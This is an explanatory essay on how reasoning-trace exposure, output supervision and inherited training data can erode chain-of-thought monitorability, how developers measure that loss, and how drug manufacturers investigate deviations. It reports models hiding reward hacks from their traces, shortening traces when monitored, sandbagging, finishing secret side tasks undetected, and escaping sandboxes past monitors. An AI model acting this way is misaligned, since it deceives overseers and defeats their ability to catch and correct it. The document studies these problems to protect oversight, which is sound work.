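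The first term directly raises the probability of traces that tend to lead to high-scoring outputs. The second term changes how the model writes outputs, but it adjusts weights that the model also uses to write traces.

After its coding experiments, OpenAI proposed keeping traces monitorable by training only against monitors without access to them. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) showed that this training can still obfuscate traces. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking traces too. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a safe-looking trace can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces that kind of trace along with the output.

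Suppose, for example, that a grader reads only the model's final report and subtracts 0.2 points if the report admits to a shortcut. Suppose also that reports admit it 60% of the time when the trace mentions the shortcut and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Traces that mention the shortcut then lose 0.12 points on average and the others lose 0.02, so mentioning it lowers the average score by 0.10 points even though the grader never sees the trace.

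A leaky grader that subtracts 0.2 points for the mention itself, but receives only 1.5% of traces, imposes an average penalty of 0.003 points. At 8% exposure, the average penalty is 0.016 points. The output grader would impose the same average penalties if it scored 3% and 16% of episodes, respectively. Developers deliberately reward outputs for looking good in much of their training, so spillover could easily put more total pressure on traces than a small leak.

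Drori and colleagues introduced two countermeasures and report a Pareto improvement, with at least one measure better and none worse. The first uses separate weights for the trace, which in principle should stop the model from generalising from outputs to traces. The second leaves the output's penalty out of the update to the trace tokens, which should stop training from favouring traces merely because safe outputs follow them.

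*Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*, a 2026 follow-up by Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, reports that obfuscation can spread to tasks outside training. Mythos Preview's exposed episodes came from computer use, office tasks and some STEM environments. If obfuscation spread from these to coding, using the model's coding traces as a baseline would understate the damage.

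### Silent cheating when no grader reads the trace

Yan and Hewitt measured how uninformative traces can become when the only fault is in the reward for the output. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same tasks. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a faulty reward for something else. Neither reward depended on the trace, so any difference within a pair came from the fault in the output reward.

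The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the model had to keep its answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward went only to answers that exceeded the limit. In the second, the model divided a preference score between two responses that people had rated as equally good, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. The correct split was 50 to 50, but the faulty reward favoured a 90 to 10 split for Gemini. The third was a set of programming problems with ten tests each, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

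Yan and Hewitt repeated this with three open-weight models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. A monitor read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim. The monitorability score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the monitor catches more hacks and flags fewer other episodes.

| Task | Hack rate with the correct reward | Hack rate with the faulty reward | Monitorability score |
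|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Preference scores | 0% | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Programming | 11% to 15% | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the episodes in which a model hacked its reward. In the word-limit task, the model mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote up to three times the allowed length. In some programming runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weak monitor with a stronger one raised the average score by only 0.09. It did not raise the score on the preference task, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

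Yan and Hewitt trained the models again without the word limit in the prompt, to test whether they had written about the limit only because the prompt told them to obey it. The average score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. The exception was the larger gpt-oss model, whose traces listed many topics to cover, which let the monitor predict a long answer.

These results contrast with OpenAI's coding experiment, in which a model with no penalty on its trace wrote more openly about its plans to cheat as training went on. The results probably differ because of how much the model had to work out each time. Writing too much, or always preferring Gemini, can become a fixed habit that needs no planning, whereas tampering with an unfamiliar repository's tests usually takes some thought. A monitor that saw the output could also have caught the word-limit hack by counting words.

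A model with exposed traces has probably also trained on some faulty output rewards, since Anthropic's checks on its environments missed some. Either problem could explain why such a model cheats without mentioning it, which makes the cause hard for an investigator to identify. Yan and Hewitt's remedy might help distinguish the two causes. They had a language model infer what behavior was actually being rewarded, added that description to half of the prompts in a new training run, and taught the model being trained to reason about that behavior even when the description was absent. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacking episodes instead of 18%, though on the preference task it also began to flag models trained with the correct reward.

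### A comparison with the traces hidden

Google has compared training with and without visible traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over that run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

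Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's thoughts were no longer visible, and hacking-related statements stayed roughly constant throughout. Spillover could have occurred in both runs, so the difference suggests direct pressure on the traces. This is some of the best evidence that exposure itself can do substantial harm, although it comes from one small run and its comparison.

This doesn't mean that spillover is generally weak. Google's model started out mentioning almost 89% of its hacks, and its rewards may have trained it less strongly to leave those mentions out of its outputs. Ideally, an investigator would have a similar comparison for every affected model, with a second run that differs only in what the grader could see. For a frontier model, that could mean repeating very expensive training.

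### Inheritance through training transcripts

Before reinforcement learning, developers commonly train a new model to imitate transcripts of good work, many of them written by earlier models. This stage, often called a warm start, gives the new model a basic way of reasoning and using tools. It raises the probability of every token in the transcripts, including those in the reasoning traces. If an earlier model had learned to leave certain remarks out of its traces, the new model can learn to do the same, even if no grader has scored the new model's traces.

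After the Mythos Preview disclosure, Redwood Research warned that future models could partly inherit obfuscated reasoning if affected models supplied their warm-start traces. It also thought it plausible that existing warm-start data contained traces that left out reasoning the model had clearly done, and that this habit transferred broadly. That could happen even if no grader had ever seen a trace by mistake.

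Choosing which transcripts to imitate can have a similar effect. Anthropic has said that filters with access to the traces selected some of the transcripts used for Mythos Preview. Suppose 10% of an earlier model's traces mention a shortcut, and a filter discards half of those and keeps the rest. The share falls to 5.3%. If each later model reproduces the share it was trained on and its transcripts go through the same filter, each round halves the odds of a mention, and the share falls to 2.7% after the second round and 1.4% after the third.

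An inherited omission may also be hard to undo. In the toy model of a fading statement, the mention rate m changes at a rate proportional to m²(1 − m)², whether mentions are penalized or rewarded. If mentions start to earn a reward, a model with a 2% mention rate therefore recovers about 67 times more slowly at first than one with a 20% rate.

Anthropic estimated in August that 0.27% of the episodes used to train Opus 4.8 had exposed traces. Published figures like this don't measure how much a model learned from transcripts of earlier models with larger exposures. To find out, a developer would have to trace where those transcripts came from and which graders were used to train the models that wrote them.

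OpenAI has evidence that such data matters for its own models too. Wang and colleagues studied the stages of a model's development and found that training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its trace contains. Copying good reasoning, even from a model with no exposure, might therefore teach a model something about shaping its traces.

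### Pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues used controllability and the ability to reason without a trace as proxies for monitorability, but they call both imperfect. A model might be able to hide its reasoning but never do so, or be able to solve a problem silently but still write out its reasoning by default. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase controllability, while better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace.

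They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

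Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of pretraining, so this cause of lost monitorability is hard to avoid. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. draganover calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship between perplexity and this ability for their models, as OpenAI has done. Investigators could then estimate how much of this ability a model should have gained from pretraining before they attribute any of it to a training error.

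Controllability is harder to predict in this way, because the effect of reinforcement learning seems to have changed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their traces. By September, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak had said that GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose over the course of reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. Anyone who had predicted Astra's controllability from the March trend would have expected a low score, and might have attributed the entire excess over that prediction to hidden pressure on its traces.

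### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

A public argument about Astra's traces began in early September 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. In 2025 he had co-written a position paper with Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asking developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are.

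Much of the alarm concerned recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets some results return to earlier layers without appearing in the trace, which weakens the main reason a hard task needs written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a 2026 commentary that collects many of the responses, quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on the danger of scaling up recurrent depth until a model reasons almost entirely without words.

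Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A trace of a thousand tokens lets a model use the results of up to a thousand successive passes, so even if each pass were twice as deep, the model would still need to write out long chains of reasoning. Several critics softened their views after this reply.

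Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the traces. The commentary's author doubted that capability could explain all of it. Based on general progress, the author would have expected Astra to solve 5-to-9-minute maths problems without a reasoning trace. The AI Security Institute's estimate was about 30 minutes, though that may be inflated.

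The commentary's author also noticed that the decline occurred mostly in tests where a model might have something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions, secret side tasks and health questions. When a prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace, Astra shortened its traces more when it was doing something wrong. A general gain in the ability to reason without writing it down would not obviously produce this pattern. It looks more like a learned tendency to leave out incriminating details, though the tests may also differ in how much written reasoning they require.

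Such a tendency may have causes other than graders accidentally seeing traces. The commentary's author suggests that newer pretraining data may include many examples of companies monitoring traces, from which a model could learn that someone is reading its own. *Monitorability Is Trainable* provides some experimental evidence that documents alone can have an effect. In it, one model's traces became less monitorable after fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which are texts that one model writes to teach another something.

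Pachocki gave a different kind of explanation, which is that reasoning models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication with people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between text they grade and text they leave alone. A grader that never receives the trace may therefore still put pressure on reasoning that closely resembles it.

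### A decline across developers

The AI Security Institute reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are getting weaker, some of them faster than it anticipated in May. It found signs of this in models from more than one company. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

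The institute tested whether models can leave specified content out of their traces when explicitly instructed to. It did not measure how often models do this without being asked.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. A newer model that the institute calls DERWENT escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

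Uninformative traces can't explain those undetected escapes, because the monitor never read any traces. More capable models may be better at making harmful actions look ordinary. Some of the recent loss of oversight would therefore probably have happened even if every grader had received the right input.

### How much to blame on the error at Anthropic

In Redwood's post on Anthropic's errors, Ryan, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. Ryan thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training in effect puts pressure on traces, but thinks the accidental exposures were not the main source of that pressure. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output, where graders are supposed to see it. What Claude learns there can then spread to the trace.

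This is close to Pachocki's explanation for OpenAI's models, and the spillover experiments make it credible. It would also help explain how the companies could differ so much even though exposed graders scored only a few percent of Anthropic's episodes. Google's comparison is some evidence against it, because hiding the traces was enough to keep statements about hacking roughly constant. But if Gemini separates its reasoning from its output more clearly than Claude does, Google's model would have had less spillover to begin with.

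Controllability scores don't settle the matter. Claude models used to control their traces much better than OpenAI's, and *Astra is hard to monitor* mentions Anthropic's accidental training as a possible reason. But Astra has since caught up, and OpenAI says this happened without significant direct grading of its traces. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher still, but it isn't a clean counterexample either, since Google discusses training on traces in its safety card.

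Redwood expects pressure on traces to affect mainly how readily a model writes down its reasoning, not how well it can solve problems without a trace. An unusual rise in that ability would therefore suggest a cause in pretraining or architecture. If remarks are missing from traces on tasks of unchanged difficulty, that would fit exposure, spillover or inheritance, and distinguishing among these three requires training records or a comparison run.

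A developer may be able to repair the traces without knowing what damaged them. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarding informative traces improved monitorability whether the damage came from trace compression, training against a monitor or synthetic documents. Because the same treatment worked in all three cases, a successful repair would provide little evidence about what had gone wrong.

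## Measuring how much monitorability was lost

A developer that discovers a trace exposure rarely has a copy of the model trained without it to compare against. It can still test how much a monitor learns from the affected model's traces, check whether the graders that saw the traces reacted to them, compare copies of the model saved at different points in training, or pay for a second training run without the exposure.

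### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, a developer has to use evidence other than the trace to establish what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of OpenAI's definition of monitorability, does this in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the prompt, run the model many times with and without the change, and measure the effect on its answers. For example, they ask who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and present the user as the author of the story in only one version. If the model's verdicts shift, the change must have influenced some of them, and a monitor should be able to tell this from the reasoning traces.

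Process tests use maths and physics problems with few possible solutions. Human experts listed every solution they could find, each of which uses at least one known theorem. A model that gets the right answer has almost certainly used one of these solutions, so the monitor should find that solution in the trace.

In an outcome-property test, the result shows how the model behaved. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

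Many of these tests concern harmless properties, such as which theorem the model used, partly because well-behaved models provide few examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor on. Guan and colleagues hope that the visibility of harmless properties indicates how visible harmful ones would be, and the correlations among their tests give this some support.

### The g-mean² score

A monitor's score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of episodes flagged by the monitor among those that have the property. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share not flagged among those that lack it.

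g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 episodes. A monitor flags 180 of the 200 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, so the TPR is 0.90, the TNR is 0.95 and the score, their product, is 0.855. After further training, the model still cheats in 200 episodes, but the monitor flags only 120 of them. The TPR drops to 0.60 and, with the TNR unchanged, the score drops to 0.57. A monitor that flags episodes by coin toss would score 0.25, and one that flags everything would score 0.

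Accuracy, the share of all episodes that the monitor judges correctly, shows much less of this loss, falling from 94% to 88% in the example. If the model cheated in only 20 of the 1,000 episodes and the monitor's two rates were as in the example, accuracy would fall only from 94.9% to 94.3%, while g-mean² would fall as far as before. Training often changes how much a model cheats, so a developer comparing two stages of training needs a score that doesn't depend on the amount of cheating.

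For process tests, the score is only the true positive rate (TPR), because these tests have no reliable negative cases. A model that gets a wrong answer may have used the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake.

Intervention tests need a more complicated formula because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Say a multiple-choice prompt includes a hint. The model picks the hinted answer in a share p₁ of episodes with the hint and p₀ without it. At least a share

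R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers in the first group must then be due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share f of those answers, the score is

g-mean² = min(1, f / R) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

where TNR₁ covers episodes in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer, and TNR₀ covers episodes without the hint.

In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. Then p₁ is 0.85, p₀ is 0.25 and R is about 0.71. The hint actually caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the hinted answers, but the researchers could not know that from the data. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets the same maximum sensitivity score as one that flags 94%. If an exposure led the model to stop mentioning the hint in a quarter of the cases where it had done so, this part of the score might not change. This problem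 disappears when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, which is one reason Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

Bürger and colleagues rederive the score from stated assumptions and add a version that counts only cases where the model needs its trace to reach the answer. That version is better for judging whether a monitor would catch a difficult plan. The original is probably more useful for measuring the damage from an exposure, since the remarks a model doesn't need are likely to disappear first.

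### Models trained to obfuscate

To check whether their tests could detect a loss of monitorability, Guan and colleagues trained models about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini in a standard setup with a broad mix of tasks, but added a reward for obfuscation.

One model was rewarded for reasoning traces that made its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability score fell sharply. Most of the drop came from the traces becoming much shorter, but the score kept falling after their length levelled off partway through training. By then, some traces were single filler words such as "Weasel".

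Another model lost reward for mentioning any of three topics, one of which was reward hacking. Its overall score did not fall, and only one of the 13 evaluations, the impossible coding tasks, showed a small drop. Guan and colleagues suspect that the penalty had little effect because the topics rarely came up in training.

An accidental exposure probably resembles the targeted penalty more than the general one. Guan and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring because it may mean that narrow pressure on traces does only narrow damage. But a developer would have missed the damage if the suite had not happened to include a test of cheating on code.

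### Why a score might fall

A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't use what is there. Anwar and colleagues separate these causes with information theory. Let q be the task, c the trace, o the output and a the property of interest, such as whether the output cheats. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the trace with the best possible one that reads only the task. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

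0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(a; c | q))

where I(a; c | q) is the information that the trace adds about the property, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the trace adds only 0.005 nats, no monitor can gain more than 10 percentage points from reading it.

The trace can be informative about the output and still be useless for monitoring, because

I(o; c | q) = I(a; c | q) + I(o; c | a, q)

The left side is everything the trace reveals about the output. The right side splits this into what the trace reveals about the property and what it reveals about the rest of the output. A trace might let a reader predict a program's structure and variable names without giving any clue that the program is written to fool the tests. A developer therefore can't show that monitorability survived an exposure just by showing that the traces still match the outputs.

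Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. They can mispredict what the model will do after writing the trace ("information gap", in Anwar and colleagues' terms), and they can misjudge whether a given output has the property ("elicitation error"). Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem in current models, which have little ability to reason in hidden codes.

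To look for an information gap, a developer could have a copy of the affected model continue from the trace several times and have the monitor judge the outputs. If the monitor does much better this way than by reading the trace, the trace may contain information in a form that the monitor doesn't understand. The developer would also have to run the copy without the trace, because a model with a fixed habit of cheating would cheat with or without it.

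### Comparing graders with and without the trace

These tests measure a model's state but don't show what caused it. OpenAI also ran three checks on the error itself, which Redwood Research reviewed.

For the first check, OpenAI had graders score episodes with and without access to the trace. Graders often disagree slightly for unrelated reasons, so OpenAI also compared two versions of the grader that had no access to the trace and slightly different prompts. Access to the trace changed the verdicts about as much as the small prompt change did.

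If seeing the trace never changes a grader's scores, the exposure puts no direct pressure on the trace, and the developer doesn't need to investigate further. OpenAI's result rules out a large effect on scores, but not a small one. Redwood thinks two graders with slightly different prompts might well disagree on 3% of episodes, in which case a 1% effect of the trace could go unnoticed.

The check would be more sensitive if it counted increases and decreases in scores separately, since random differences should raise about as many scores as they lower, while a penalty only lowers them. Suppose random differences raise 1.5% of scores and lower 1.5%, and the trace lowers a further 1%. Among 10,000 episodes, about 150 scores would go up and 250 would go down, which is very unlikely by chance. But if the trace lowered only 0.1% of scores, the developer would need about 240,000 episodes for an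 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Redwood considers an effect of around 0.1% quite possible even after a test has ruled out 1%.

The developer should include episodes from the start of the affected stage. If a model has already learned to leave out a penalised remark, its late episodes won't contain that remark, and a comparison using only those episodes will show no effect.

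### Following the score through training

As a second check, OpenAI measured the monitorability score on copies of the model saved during the affected part of training. The score stayed fairly constant, which is good evidence against a broad loss of monitorability like the one in the model rewarded for unpredictable traces.

An exposure can reduce monitorability even if the score stays constant, because ordinary training also changes the score. If ordinary training would have raised a model's score from 0.70 to 0.75 and an exposure lowered it by 0.05, the developer would see no change. Guan and colleagues tracked the score through two large training runs without deliberate pressure on the trace, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, it rose considerably at first and then mostly levelled off, though it dropped noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. The changes largely followed the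 length of the traces. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks the same score in two other models, and its title refers to monitorability that a model gains from training without any reward for it.

The score can also fall without any loss of monitorability. In one of OpenAI's tests, the prompt tells the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous weapons, and gives it an incorrect answer to use. The score on this test dropped during a frontier training run, as if the model had begun to hide that it was underperforming on purpose. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the drop to random variation. The model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so many of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers, and the monitor was right not to flag them.

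To correct for this, they split the samples for each problem. They run the model 30 times with the change in the prompt and 30 times without it. They use 60% of each set to test whether the change has a real effect, meaning one at least 1.96 times its standard error, and compute the score only from the other 40%. Without the split, the samples that exaggerated the effect would also determine the score. They report no score when fewer than 10% of problems pass the test, as happened from about step 600 of the run.

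Other developers have begun to use this method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. Such comparisons may be useful to customers, but they can't show how a particular mistake affected a model. Studies also use different cut-offs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* keeps only tests in which the change affected at least 5% of cases, so its scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

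### Repeating the training

For its third check, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the error had not affected the monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

A second run without the fault, like Google's small run with the traces hidden, is the best of the three checks for finding the cause, because spillover and growing ability should affect both runs.

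A rerun has limits too. Zhou and Tao's small runs ended with very different rates of cheating when only the random seed differed, so one pair of runs could hide a moderate effect or suggest one that isn't there. If both runs start from a model that has already learned from damaged transcripts, comparing them won't reveal what they inherited from it. A rerun also reveals only the differences that the developer measures. If OpenAI's score doesn't register the loss of a rare remark, two runs can get the same score even though only one still produces the remark.

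The result for GPT-5.4 Instant is also weak evidence about GPT-5.4 Thinking, which may have had different tasks, more training or a grader that reacted differently. The public evidence for GPT-5.4 Thinking consists of the comparison of graders, the constant score and OpenAI's separate experiments with deliberate grading.

### A remark in one trace out of a thousand

Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every 1,000 traces before the affected stage and never does afterward. A developer who already knew the old rate could apply the sampling formula for grader inputs. About 3,000 traces without such a mention would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

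Usually the developer would have to measure the old rate as well, using a copy of the model from before the affected stage. With equal numbers of traces from the earlier and later models, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level is six mentions in the earlier traces and none in the later ones. The developer needs nearly 8,000 traces from each model to have an 80% chance of finding at least six mentions in the earlier ones.

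Reading the traces is a modest amount of work for a company that trains frontier models, and a language model could do the first reading. If it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary traces, a person would have to check about 80 false alarms in the earlier set to find about eight real mentions. Knowing what to look for is harder. A search for remarks about power would not reveal that the model had stopped mentioning doubts about its instructions, for example.

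The change would almost certainly not show up in the monitorability score. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of cheating, and in one of every 1,000 cheating episodes it does so only because of the remark. Without the remark, the TPR falls from 0.900 to 0.899. With a TNR of 0.95, the score falls from 0.855 to 0.854. Detecting such a small drop in TPR would take about 1.4 million cheating episodes from each version of the model. If the remark is unrelated to the properties in the tests, the score won't fall at all.

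A constant score could still correctly measure what a monitor can catch. Redwood points out that a model that no longer mentions troubling aims would probably still reveal a harmful action in its trace when it tried one. But the developer loses an early sign that something is wrong with the model's aims, which it could have investigated before the model did any harm.

### Redwood's verdict

Redwood concludes that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying the affected models. For example, if news of the error had raised someone's estimate of the risk by 10 points, the investigation would lower it by 8. The 80% figure is not the probability that the traces are undamaged.

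Redwood also tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the error taught these models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. It does not think this would make the models much more dangerous directly. But such suppression could have hidden evidence of misalignment, allowed subtle misbehaviour, and passed the problem on to later models trained on their outputs.

Both figures are personal judgements that depend on how much you trust OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share why. They may have read enough traces, or had monitors read enough, to know that such remarks never appeared in as many as 0.1% of them. Redwood says the case looks very reasonable if you assume the missing information is favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if you assume OpenAI chose what to publish in order to reassure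 people. Redwood's own view is closest to a middle position that relies only on the evidence it could see.

The 80% seems generous for rare remarks, since none of the three checks could have detected their loss. It is easier to defend for catching harmful actions, which the score measures more directly and which matters more for the immediate risk of using a model.

### Secret-keeping in Mythos Preview

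The most worrying measurement for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded undetected in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning traces, up from about 0% for earlier models. It calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its trace contains.

The result was less clear on a second test, Minimal-LinuxBench, which also involves a secret side task and which Anthropic thinks is closer to how its own staff use the model. Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus on this test, depending on the setting. Anthropic also notes that both tests may be unrealistically hard for the model in one respect, because the prompt contains the secret task. This could make the model more likely to mention the task than it would be to mention a hidden aim acquired in training.

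In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the training error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August it had apparently become more certain, and thezvi reports that it now believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that the traces had become less faithful.

The rise from 0% to 3.8% can't establish that by itself, because Mythos Preview is also more capable than the earlier models. Anthropic says the capability gap between it and Opus 4.6 is larger than the gaps between previous releases. Anthropic also found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable it has tested at controlling its trace and completing covert side tasks. A general growth in ability could explain this, but so could a habit inherited from Mythos Preview.

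Mythos Preview may itself have learned to write guarded traces from the transcripts of older Claude models. According to Anthropic, this chain of imitation goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Spillover is another possible cause, since Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles reasoning in its replies to users.

The older models were also exposed to the error, but this is a weaker objection to the comparison than it seemed in April, at least for Opus 4.6. In August, Anthropic estimated that model's exposure at only 0.2%, so it is fairly close to an unexposed model.

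Even a clear rise in control over the trace would not show how much monitorability had fallen. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models, using six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, and found that the relationship depended on both the kind of control and the evaluation.

Anthropic could get a better estimate without repeating the whole run, because the large error affected only computer use, office work and some STEM tasks. Suppose the share of shortcuts missing from the trace rose from 10% in Opus 4.6 to 30% in Mythos Preview on office tasks, but only from 10% to 22% on coding tasks that had no exposure. General causes such as greater capability should affect both, so the extra 8-point rise on office tasks would be a rough estimate of the damage from the exposure. The estimate would be too low if the habit of omitting shortcuts had spread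 from office work to coding, and too high if Mythos Preview had improved more at office work for other reasons. Comparing copies of the model saved before and after the exposed training would help separate these possibilities.

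## How drug manufacturers investigate a deviation

A developer that discovers a trace exposure has a finished model, a known fault in its training, and tests that could miss the damage. Drug manufacturers have long had detailed rules for similar situations. They call a departure from the approved process or specification a deviation, and they must investigate a serious one even if the product passes its tests.

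Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), a federal district court in New Jersey noted that the official tests of finished drugs are minimum requirements, based on the assumption that the manufacturer followed good practice. After a deviation, that assumption may be false, so a passing result is weaker evidence than usual.

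In an invented example, a company makes two syrups in the same heated tank. It has to mix its children's fever syrup at 60 to 65 °C, because the active ingredient doesn't fully dissolve at lower temperatures. It mixes its cough syrup at 52 °C. One afternoon, an operator finishes mixing batch 118 of the fever syrup, notices that it looks cloudy and checks the display, which reads 52 °C.

### The rules and the quality unit

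The US rules are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978). Section 211.22 requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, procedures and finished products. The unit also reviews production records to check for errors and make sure that any were fully investigated.

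This authority matters because production managers have schedules to meet. The supervisor of the syrup tank may believe that batch 118 is fine, but only the quality unit can release it. In the European Union, a Qualified Person with additional legal responsibilities must certify each batch before the company sells it.

The main EU text on investigations is the European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013). The Commission aligned it with Q10, a guideline on quality systems from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common standards for medicines.

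| Subject | US rules | EU Chapter 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a batch | 211.22: the quality control unit approves or rejects it | 1.4(xv): a Qualified Person certifies it |
| Departing from a procedure | 211.100(b): staff record and justify any deviation | 1.8(vii): staff fully record any significant deviation |
| Investigating | 211.192: the company thoroughly investigates unexplained discrepancies and failed specifications, even after distribution | 1.4(xiv) and 1.8(vii): the company looks for the root cause |
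| Correcting and preventing | Not mentioned in 211.192 | 1.4(xiv): the company acts on the findings and checks that the action worked |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) interprets section 211.192 as requiring a thorough investigation of any discrepancy. On this reading, the company must investigate batch 118 even though it already knows that someone used the wrong setting. FDA also considers corrective and preventive action an implicit part of the requirement, and cites Q10 in support. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates what inspectors are likely to expect.

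The EU chapter is under revision to align it with ICH's newer guideline on risk. The Irish medicines regulator's *General Regulatory Update* (HPRA, 2026) still listed the new version as a draft in May 2026.

### Recording the deviation and holding the batch

The operator immediately records the temperature, the time and the cloudy appearance. Batch 118 stays in quarantine, and the company stops using the tank until it knows whether the next batch is at risk.

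The quality unit then classifies the deviation, often as minor, major or critical. The class determines how much work the investigation will involve. A correct temperature written in the wrong column might be minor. The deviation in batch 118 is at least major, because some bottles could contain too much of the drug for a child.

The European Medicines Agency's edition of *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) recommends a more formal process when a decision is more important or the subject is more uncertain or complex. A formal process may include a team from several departments, an experienced facilitator and a separate written report. A lack of staff or money is not an acceptable reason to choose a less formal process.

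The first classification may be wrong. An inspector at the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, warns in *A fresh look at an old topic* (2020) that some problems look minor until someone assesses them, and that a fault may have gone undetected for some time.

### Finding the root cause

The immediate cause, which is easy to find, is that the operator left the tank at the cough syrup's setting. Under the EU chapter, before the company can record "human error", retrain the operator and close the case, it has to justify that conclusion and take care that it has not overlooked a fault in the process, the procedure or the wider system.

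One common method is to keep asking why, often about five times. Why was the tank at 52 °C? The control screen had kept the setting from the previous batch. Why did the operator not notice? The batch record has a box to tick for "temperature set" but no space for the number. Why did nobody else notice? The procedure doesn't require a second person to check the setting before mixing starts.

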